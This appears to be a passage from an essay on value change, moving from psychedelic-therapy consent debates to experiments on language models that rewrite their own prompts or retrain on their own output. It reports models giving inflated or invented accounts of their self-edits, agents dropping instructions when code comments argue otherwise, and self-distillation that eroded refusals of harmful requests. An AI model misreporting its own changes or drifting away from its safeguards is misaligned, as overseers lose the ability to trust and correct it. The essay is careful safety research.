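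Pettigrew acknowledges that the method's advice can depend on how much detail someone uses to describe the outcomes. In one of his examples, adopting a girl called Sophie scores 2 and not adopting her scores 1. When he also specifies whether Sophie will be introverted or extroverted, and how her parent's values will shift as her character becomes clear, adopting scores 0 and not adopting scores 1. He recommends including every detail that any of the person's past, present or possible future selves would care about. This solves the formal problem, but someone facing a transformative choice may have no idea what their future self will care about.

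### Working towards a value

Irene could also start visiting the convent on Sundays. Agnes Callard thinks people acquire most new values this way, by working towards a value they only partly understand rather than switching preferences all at once. She calls this aspiration, and Kähönen borrowed the idea to explain what happens after a psychedelic epiphany.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Callard's example is someone who wants to become a wine connoisseur. At first he can't taste what experts taste, so he can't be drinking the wine for those qualities. But he has what Callard calls a proleptic reason, a provisional reason to pursue a good he doesn't yet fully grasp. He trusts that there is something to appreciate, and he understands it better with each bottle. Callard thinks that even becoming a parent is less abrupt than Paul suggests, because people often spend years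 thinking about it before they try for a baby.

One of Pettigrew's characters fits this account well. Giang values seriousness in everything and thinks joking with friends is a waste of time. But he would like to care slightly less about seriousness and slightly more about frivolity, as his friend Gail does, and he knows that spending time with her will have that effect. He already wants the change, he can see an example of it in Gail, and he can stop seeing her if he finds he is becoming silly. Most deliberate attempts to change one's own values would be safer if they had these three features.

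Callard's account also explains better than Paul's why someone would choose one unknown over another. Irene wants to become a nun because she thinks that life is good in some way, not just to find out what it is like, so she has a reason to prefer the convent to the army. But an aspirant can be wrong about where she is heading. A man who begins by wanting to appreciate wine may end up caring mainly about impressing his guests. Because his standards change along the way, he may think he is making progress and not notice that he has moved away from what he first wanted.

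The account fits daily meditation, which people can reconsider as they go, better than a single session of psilocybin.

### How well people foresee their own change

These proposals all work better if people can predict how they will change. In 2013 the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson reported an "end of history illusion", in which people underestimate how much they will change. They surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about their personalities, values and tastes. Young, middle-aged and older people all said they had changed a lot over the past ten years but expected to change relatively little over the next ten.

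One criticism is that this compares a prediction with a memory. If people exaggerate how much they have changed, accurate predictions would still look too small. The objection is serious because remembered change matches measured change poorly. But memory probably isn't the whole explanation, because Wright and colleagues used panel data rather than memories and also found that people think personality is more stable than it is. A better test of the illusion would record people's predictions about their values and then measure the same people's values ten years later.

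People also seem to predict their feelings poorly. Villiger describes research in which people with paraplegia, kidney failure or cancer rated their wellbeing higher than healthy people imagined their own would be with those conditions. This fits Paul's view that people can't know what such a life is like. However, a 2022 meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli found that people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones. If so, we must either doubt ordinary decisions too or accept that rough predictions are good enough for both kinds of decision.

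That meta-analysis concerned feelings, and someone could correctly predict how happy she will be but be wrong about what will make her happy. For values, other people's experience may be a better guide than imagination. Pettigrew cites work by the psychologist Anat Bardi suggesting that emigrants' values shift towards those of the country they move to. Aneri can therefore make a reasonable guess about how joining the police would change her values by looking at police officers. The direction of change is harder to guess with psychedelics, and the hopes of people in the Freiburg survey didn't predict it.

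### Can a patient consent to new values?

Doctors generally need a patient's informed consent before treatment. Jacobs (2023), in *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy*, argues that patients can't give it for psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy, at least in the usual sense, because informed consent has two functions and consent to this treatment can serve only one of them.

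One function of consent is to authorise the doctor to act. This doesn't require full understanding, since people can validly agree to marry without knowing what marriage will be like. Jacobs thinks a well-prepared patient can authorise psychedelic therapy. The other function is to help the patient choose a treatment that suits his values. A Jehovah's Witness who agrees to an operation without realising that it involves a blood transfusion has signed the form for a treatment that violates his values. Jacobs argues that a patient considering psilocybin can't judge whether it suits his values, because he can't imagine the experience and it may change the values he is judging by.

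Jacobs cites a pooled analysis of psilocybin studies in which 18% of participants said their values had changed for the better and 5% said they had changed for the worse. For relationships with other people, the figures were 25% and 7%. Participants gave these ratings after taking psilocybin, so some of the 18% might have objected to the change beforehand. Jacobs's case for lasting personal change rests partly on a rise in openness after psilocybin, which the London trial did not find. Large changes in values now look less common than the early studies suggested, but a patient may still want to know about a one-in-twenty risk that their values will change for the worse.

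Jacobs's most striking evidence comes from the smokers at Johns Hopkins, who joined the trial to quit. Afterwards, many of them described quitting as one of the trial's least important effects. He takes this as a sign that a treatment can move someone far from the concerns that brought them to it.

Doctors already perform some procedures that transform people, such as fertility treatment and gender-affirming surgery. Jacobs replies that those patients want the transformation, whereas a depressed patient would usually be satisfied if the depression lifted and nothing else changed. He concedes that the distinction is less clear for someone who is dying and wants to see life differently.

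### Knowing what one wants to leave

Villiger (2024), in *Giving Consent to the Ineffable*, accepts Jacobs's demanding standard for the sake of argument and tries to show that many patients can meet it. Even a patient who doesn't know what psilocybin will be like knows what depression is like and that he wants it to end.

Villiger contrasts the severely depressed man with Paul's example of a saxophonist who was born blind and is considering surgery that would let him see. The saxophonist has built a good life around sound and touch, and he can't tell whether sight would improve that life or ruin it. The depressed man has much less to lose. Villiger compares him to a trans person in an argument by the philosopher Rachel McKinnon. If the trans person is almost certain to be unhappy without transitioning, and may be happy if she does, she can reasonably choose to transition without knowing what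 it will be like.

The argument works only if the treatment is unlikely to make things worse, so Villiger turns to the trials published by early 2024. In a meta-analysis, 57% of patients responded to psychedelic therapy and 45% went into remission. Negative symptoms after the session affected 0.9% of participants both at Johns Hopkins (250 people) and at a Swiss laboratory (110 people). Villiger thinks these figures are good enough for Paul's reflective replacement, so a patient can rely on them when he can't imagine the outcome.

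These figures are good evidence about symptoms, at least for the kinds of patient who took part. People with a personal or family history of psychosis or bipolar disorder couldn't join the trials, and Villiger expects the risks to be greater outside carefully supervised settings. But the figures don't answer Jacobs's question about values. The Swiss figure seems to come from the same pooled studies in which 5% of participants said their values had changed for the worse. A count of psychiatric symptoms wouldn't include a patient who feels well but has lost interest in his marriage. Jacobs observes that even a regret rate of 0% among vampires would not be very reassuring.

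Wanting to leave one's present state is also a reason to try any treatment that works. Villiger says that patients need a transformative experience to recover, but people also recover on antidepressants. Jacobs notes that the only trial published at the time that compared psilocybin with standard treatment found no significant difference in their antidepressant effects. If further trials confirm this, a patient worried about losing his values could try antidepressants first. Villiger's argument is strongest for people who have already tried antidepressants without success, and they are often the ones who consider psychedelic therapy.

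Consent is further complicated if depression has already changed what the patient wants. Villiger describes how it can leave people numb and make them see the future through a negative filter. A man who no longer cares about his friends may not list them among the things he wants to protect, although he would have put them first when he was healthy. The values he held before he became ill may be a better standard than the ones he has when he signs the consent form, and his family may remember those earlier values more clearly than he does.

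Villiger is more doubtful about smokers. He infers from their later remarks that smoking hadn't made them very unhappy, and that they hadn't understood what the treatment would mean for them. He sensibly suggests that smokers should usually try other methods first, but his inference is weak. The smokers ranked the effects of the treatment after it had changed their outlook, so their ranking is poor evidence of what mattered to them before. Their repeated attempts to quit suggest that quitting had mattered a good deal.

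### What clinicians could tell patients

Smith and Sisti, whose proposal both Jacobs and Villiger discuss, think patients can consent if doctors tell them more than they would about an ordinary psychiatric drug. They suggest warning patients that they may feel "that everything is somehow connected" and may become more spiritual or more open to new ideas. They point out that people also consent to marriage, new jobs and psychotherapy without being able to imagine them fully. Smith and Appelbaum add that patients could talk to people who have already had the treatment.

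Villiger doubts the comparison with marriage and jobs. A relationship usually changes people gradually, and someone who dislikes a new job can leave it. A single psychedelic session may change a patient within hours, and the patient can't undo the change. Psychotherapy gives patients more chances to stop, but Jacobs quotes two writers on psychoanalysis, Saks and Golshan, who compare deep therapy to a religious conversion. Once such a change has happened, the patient may not want to be any different.

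Better information still helps, even if it can't convey what the experience is like. Villiger notes that a patient who has heard of ego dissolution will at least recognise it when it happens. Jacobs would tell patients that the treatment may be among the most meaningful experiences of their lives, that not everyone finds it a good one, and that the illness they want treated may later seem unimportant. He also suggests replacing "informed consent" with something like "reflective choice", so that neither side pretends to know more than they do. The new name might prompt a frank conversation, which seems more useful than the name itself.

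Telling a patient that he may become more spiritual could also make that change more likely, because psychedelics may strengthen people's expectations. Villiger raises the same worry about former patients' stories. A clinician can't prevent this by keeping quiet, since the patient has probably read more exaggerated claims in a magazine, but she can describe people who changed little or were disappointed as well as those who were transformed.

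She could also ask the patient which of his values he would be most sorry to lose, and tell him what the trials found about them. If he names his ambition, he still won't know what it would be like to care less about his career, but he can decide whether to take the risk.

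## Language models that rewrite their own instructions

An AI system can try a change on a copy of itself before deciding whether to keep it, which none of the people in these studies could do. Researchers have begun to give some systems the tools to change themselves.

Most such systems run on a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Before each conversation the model also reads a system prompt, which contains its standing instructions and sometimes a statement of its values. A system like this can change itself in several ways:

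- It can edit its own instructions.
- It can add to its memory, which holds notes on past tasks that it consults later.
- It can rewrite its code, including the tools it works with.
- It can train on text it has produced, which changes its weights.
- It can help to build its successor, for example by writing the code that trains a new model.

Editing a system's instructions, memory or tools can make it less safe even when its weights don't change. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) cites work by Shao and colleagues in which changes to memory, tools and workflows made systems less safe, as did retraining. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes a way to study memory separately. Researchers keep the model fixed while the agent stores and reuses its experience, and they test the agent's safety before and after.

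Recent experiments cover every item on the list except building a successor. In the self-training experiments, though, researchers designed the process without input from the model. Those experiments provide evidence about the effects of such changes, but little about which changes a system would choose.

### Fifty-four runs of self-revision

Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, gave six models an empty system prompt and tools for rewriting it. In each round, the model read its current prompt, drafted a new one and tested it in conversations with a copy of itself. It then either adopted a draft or declared that no further change would help. Each model had three runs with instructions to create a better version of itself, three with instructions to create a happier version, and three with no goal. Runs usually had a limit of 20 rounds.

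| Model | Runs it ended by choice (of 9) | Average rounds (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 2.8 (1–10) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 3.0 (1–7) |
| Grok-4 | 6 | 12.6 (6–20) |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 | 13.7 (3–20) |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 | 17.7 (4–20) |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 18.0 (2–20) |

The average for GPT-4o counts one run as 20 rounds, but Stroganov let that run continue to 101 rounds and the model still hadn't stopped. The models that stopped early also discarded the largest share of the prompts they wrote. Claude Opus discarded 72%, while GPT-4o discarded 4%.

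Clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared from the first round in most of each model's nine runs. No model wrote down a value that favoured deception, manipulation or seeking power. However, in 22 of the 54 runs, a later prompt dropped words for honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty that an earlier one had contained. Only one run supports the claim that value words can last through a hundred rounds.

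### Why lasting words don't show lasting behaviour

Stroganov analysed the values in the prompts, and points out that this doesn't show whether the models' behaviour stayed the same. Stroganov also asked five of the models about their values without any self-written prompt. Each model's final prompts resembled its own answers more than they resembled any other model's. The same words probably kept returning because the same trained model, whose weights never changed, kept writing them. That repetition is evidence of the model's values, but it doesn't show that rewriting its own instructions is a safe way for a model to change itself.

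A model can also delete words from its instructions without much effect. In one run, Claude Sonnet cut its prompt from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." The new prompt no longer mentioned helpfulness, but in its own tests the model found no loss of ability compared with a 50-word version.

A rewritten prompt can keep its familiar words and still change in an important way. The user, the person the model is supposed to serve, was mentioned in 99% of the prompts when the goal was to improve, but in only 31% when the goal was to become happier. A search for words like "honesty" would miss this difference. Nobody tested whether the happier versions were less useful.

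Stroganov compared answers for a sample of the changes that models had adopted while trying to improve. For each change, the model answered one of its own test questions under the old prompt and again under the new one. The model running the old prompt then picked the better answer without being told which prompt had produced each one. Its choice counted only if it picked the same answer in both orders.

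| Model | New answer better | Old answer better | No consistent choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 20 |

This comes closer than any of the human studies to testing whether the earlier self accepts the result. GPT-5.1's earlier version chose the old answer more than twice as often as the new one, although the model had adopted all of those changes. Most of Claude's wins came from its first change, when the old prompt was empty. But across the five models, a self-written prompt beat having no prompt in only 9 of 16 comparisons, so even the first change was unreliable.

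GPT-4o's behaviour may have survived a hundred rounds because the rewriting changed almost nothing. But the test compared each prompt only with the one just before it, so a hundred changes too small to notice could still have added up, as they do in the thought experiment where Gandhi takes pacifism-reducing pills one at a time. The questions weren't very searching either. GPT-4o wrote them itself, and 78% were routine requests, while only 4% raised a difficult ethical issue. The judge also chose the better answer, which isn't necessarily the one that best fits GPT-4o's values.

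### Coding agents that could edit their values

In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 5 value statements based on the four broad groups in Schwartz's circle. The openness statement, for example, told the agent to prefer a bold transformation to a safe, incremental tweak. One comparison group received no value statement, and another received irrelevant text of similar length. Each agent then spent up to 15 sessions improving a program, starting each session from the code it had last saved.

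In the main experiments, the researchers restored the original value statement before every session. In a follow-up on one programming-contest problem, they let agents revise their values and carry the revisions forward, with ten runs for each starting statement. Agents that started with openness averaged 557,242 points, down from 571,927 with fixed values. Those that started with conservation averaged 536,851, up from 511,544. The gap between the best and worst of the six groups shrank from about 60,000 points to about 20,000.

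Some narrowing was likely anyway, because the highest and lowest of six averages are usually partly due to luck. The p-values for the two shifts were 0.009 and 0.045, and neither would remain significant after a strict correction for testing six groups. More importantly, the scores measure how well the programs worked. Two agents can write equally good programs while following very different principles, so the result doesn't show that their values converged.

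On a preliminary reading, most of the statements became highly specific to the task, and they tended to grow to several times their original length. Schwartz defines a value as something that holds across situations, so a statement full of advice about one contest problem has largely stopped being a statement of values. Similarly, a doctor who writes "be brave" on a card and adds to it after every shift could end up with good advice about chest drains but little help in deciding whether to report a colleague.

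The researchers did not let the agents edit their safety rules, so the experiment can't show whether those rules would have changed in the same way.

### When instructions oppose trained values

A statement of values in a prompt matters only if the model acts on it. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* with GPT-5 mini, Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1. Each agent received an instruction that favoured one value over another, then worked through 12 coding tasks without editing its own instructions. In half of the experiments, comments in the code urged the agent to do the opposite. The researchers tested three pairs of values, favouring each value in turn, and ran each experiment ten times per model.

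In one experiment, models were told to send out user records without anonymising them, so that the data would be more useful. GPT-5 mini always complied when there were no comments, but disobeyed almost every time when comments urged privacy. When the instruction was to skip a security check to save time and the comments argued for security, GPT-5 mini was disobeying in every run by the ninth task. Haiku 4.5 also gave way to comments favouring privacy, and to comments favouring security over convenience, but when told to skip the check to save time, it kept doing so despite the comments. Neither model drifted much away from privacy or security.

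Grok Code Fast 1 was the exception, as it sometimes stopped following an instruction to protect privacy when comments included the argument that the full data would be more useful. We therefore can't always rely on a model's trained values to favour safety.

Saebo and colleagues conclude that agents more readily abandon instructions that oppose strongly held values. That is plausible, but the arguments on the two sides may not have been equally strong. One of the privacy comments was a mandatory notice about auditors and fines, and it's hard to write an equally alarming comment about slightly less accurate data. An agent may also have taken the notice for a newer order from the same employer.

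Either way, the prompt didn't determine what the agent did. This is another reason to doubt that an agent with a stable prompt will behave consistently. It is also mildly reassuring, because a model that wrote itself a bad instruction might not follow it. The Tibetan monastics showed a similar gap between what they professed and what they would do with the medicine.

### Training on one's own output

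Retraining changes the weights, so it can change whatever the prompt leaves untouched. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) started with two models that refused or safely answered 20 harmful requests. They attached a harmless remark, such as "Excellent", to each request, then trained each model to respond without the remark as it would have responded with it. Each updated model supplied the answers for the next step.

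The researchers tested the models on 440 other harmful requests. Phi-4's compliance rate rose from 26% to 94%, and Qwen3's from 31% to 97%. These figures come from the point in training when the models were most harmful, excluding later stages when they had begun to produce nonsense. The remark "I like Owls" had a similar effect, while "Do not help with my request" did not. Larger versions of Qwen3 deteriorated more than smaller ones.

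Attaching the remark to a request did not make the original models more compliant, so a check before training would have found nothing wrong. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect, but have not established, that the remark slightly shifts the first few words of an answer, where safety training has most of its effect, and that repeated training amplifies the shift.

It's unclear how often this would happen by accident. Training on randomly chosen harmless requests caused no harm. The researchers found harmless requests that raised compliance to 53–83%, but only by using an already harmful model to search for them.

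Methods closer to ordinary self-improvement have had smaller effects. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) reports that after 500 steps of self-training, refusal rates in models from three families fell by roughly 25 percentage points, to between 70% and 75%. *SEABench* (2026) tested agents that improve without retraining and found 1,105 safety failures in 3,435 attempts (32%), compared with 833 (24%) for agents that had not changed.

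Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, urge caution about results like these. They put Qwen3-8B through three rounds of self-training on mathematics and ran the same tests on a frozen copy. A first check with ten harmful requests suggested that refusals had dropped by 10 percentage points, but the drop disappeared with 50 requests. In three repetitions of the check, the changes were −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 points. Xu and colleagues conclude only that any change was smaller than about 11 points, which is consistent with either real harm or no harm.

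Self-training can evidently weaken refusals, though how much depends heavily on the method. It's harder to say whether a value has changed. A model that starts answering dangerous questions may have lost only a habit of opening with "I can't help with that", which never reflected a deeper concern. The answers would be just as harmful either way.

### What a saved copy makes possible

Researchers can't compare a person who has changed themselves with an unchanged copy, so they struggle to separate the effect of a drug from ageing, expectation or chance. With software, they can run the changed and unchanged versions side by side. Xu and colleagues found that this comparison matters because even a frozen copy of a model, which hadn't trained at all, appeared to have lost the ability to solve nine of 200 problems and gained the ability to solve six when it was retested. Being able to copy models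 weakens the inference from people to AI, because we could find out some things about a model that we can't find out about people.

The inference is weaker still if an AI system can test a change before adopting it. L. A. Paul argues that nobody can know what being a vampire is like without becoming one. An AI system could make the change to a copy of itself and watch how the copy behaves. It still wouldn't learn what being changed is like, if it is like anything, but knowing what the changed version would do is usually enough to protect one's values.

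However, a test protects a system only against changes the test can detect. Suppose a test detects a rise in harmful answers only above 11 percentage points, and each round of self-training adds 5. If the system compares each version only with the previous one, every round will pass, and after ten rounds the rise will be 50 points. Comparing with the original instead would reveal the problem in the third round, when the rise reaches 15 points. A saved original therefore gives an AI system something like the fence that Gandhi needed, provided the system keeps comparing new versions with it.

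Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) argue in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* that a self-modifying system may be changing how well it can learn from later correction, which a test of its current behaviour doesn't show. In their small simulation, a learner that kept optimising past a set limit stayed almost as accurate as one that had stopped, but gained 12% less from the same correction. That difference is tiny compared with the variation between runs, so the simulation illustrates the problem but is weak evidence for it. They still make a sensible proposal, that a system should adopt a change only if it remains correctable afterwards, and that the check should be kept where the system can't edit it.

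The ability to restore an earlier version also weakens the inference. Liang and colleagues reset their agents' values before every session, but a patient who no longer cares about his marriage can't have his earlier brain restored. Still, someone has to notice the problem and control the backup, and restoring a system doesn't undo what it did in the meantime.

The largest difference between people and language models here is that an unchanged earlier version of a model can judge the result. The Russian nobleman wanted his wife to do this for him, but she would age along with him, while a saved model stays the same. If developers always consulted the saved model, the evidence that people come to approve of whatever they have become would matter much less for AI. But the saved model also keeps its old mistakes, and might reject an improvement for the same reason that a committed murderer would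 refuse a pill to make him gentle.

A system or its developers could do all of these things. In Stroganov's experiment, the models had copies to test and were free to reject any draft, yet GPT-5.1 repeatedly adopted changes that its earlier version judged worse. None of the models' 631 notes and explanations mentioned that a single test conversation might be misleading. The advantages of software weaken the inference only for systems that use them well.

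### Difficulties that people and models share

Training can have effects that nobody foresaw, which strengthens the inference. The argument that agents will protect their goals assumes that they can tell what a change will do to them. The woman who went on a retreat about no-self can hardly have expected to spend the next nine years afraid to go out, and there is no obvious reason why training a model with the word "Excellent" would make it explain how to build weapons. The two mechanisms have little in common, but both cases show that the assumption is weak.

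Unreliable self-reports also strengthen the comparison with people, at least as a lesson about method. After its 49th round, GPT-4o described its new prompt as a "remarkable evolution", but it had mostly replaced adjectives, such as "Enhanced" with "Unbounded". Grok-4 added the words "health literacy" to a list and called the result "a genuine step forward". A copy of Claude Opus complained that its prompt kept mentioning sycophancy, but the word wasn't in the prompt. When the tester pointed this out, the copy agreed it had made the complaint up. In the ReSource Project, people's ratings of their own helpfulness were just as poor a guide to how their generosity had changed, so researchers studying either kind of change should measure behavior.

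The physical differences between brains and language models count against any more precise comparison. Psilocybin acts on serotonin receptors, which have no counterpart in a system prompt, so we can't use figures from the psilocybin trials to estimate how often a model's values will change for the worse. Even a close resemblance in what people and models say about themselves would be weak evidence of a deeper similarity, because the models learned to write from people. When GPT-4o was revising itself to be happier, it ended one run with a prompt about "the boundless dance of existence", and its training data presumably included many accounts of spiritual awakening.

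### Building contemplative principles into AI

Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025), in *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*, draw a much more hopeful lesson from the human cases. They argue that fixed rules will fail once AI systems become capable enough to find ways round them, and that developers should instead shape how a system understands itself and the world. They propose four principles from Buddhism:

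- Mindfulness would have the system monitor its own workings, so that it notices goals it wasn't meant to have.
- Emptiness would have it treat every goal and belief as approximate and dependent on context, so that it doesn't pursue any of them rigidly.
- Non-duality would soften the boundary between itself and others, so that it has less reason to treat them as opponents.
- Boundless care would have it seek the flourishing of all beings.

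Developers could write these principles into the rules a model uses to criticise its own answers, reward reasoning that reflects them, or design new kinds of system around them. Laukkonen and colleagues tried the simplest version by prompting GPT-4o to reflect on the principles. Its score on the AILuminate safety benchmark improved, particularly when they combined the principles. They also argue that methods for correcting human biases may work on systems trained on human language and culture.

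Emptiness is the most attractive part of the proposal. Gandhi's reasoning about the pill suggests that a machine with the wrong goal would resist losing it, whereas one that held its goals lightly might let people correct it. But that machine might hold its good goals lightly too. Some meditators in the Varieties study lost enjoyment or drive, which most people would want to keep. Laukkonen and colleagues could reply that boundless care would remain as an anchor, but care would then have to be exempt from emptiness. That would make it a fixed moral axiom, and they list reliance on universal moral axioms among the problems with existing approaches.

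Caring about all beings equally is also a more radical goal than it sounds. Maya threw away her insecticide when she decided that ants could suffer. A powerful system that gave ants the same weight as people might do things that very few people would accept.

The human evidence offers limited support for the other principles. Three months of compassion training made people somewhat more generous, which is encouraging for the principle of care. But studying the doctrine of no-self, without long practice in meditation, didn't seem to make the Tibetan monastics less selfish. A language model that has read about non-duality is in much the same position, and it isn't obvious what would count as practice for it. Mindfulness depends on accurate self-observation, and Claude Opus couldn't reliably report which words were in its own prompt.

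The benchmark result shows that a prompt about care and wisdom can make a model's answers safer, but not that the principles would survive retraining or arguments for something else in a codebase's comments. A better test would be to train one copy of a model on the four principles and another on plain instructions to be careful and kind, put both through many rounds of self-training, and compare each with the saved original.
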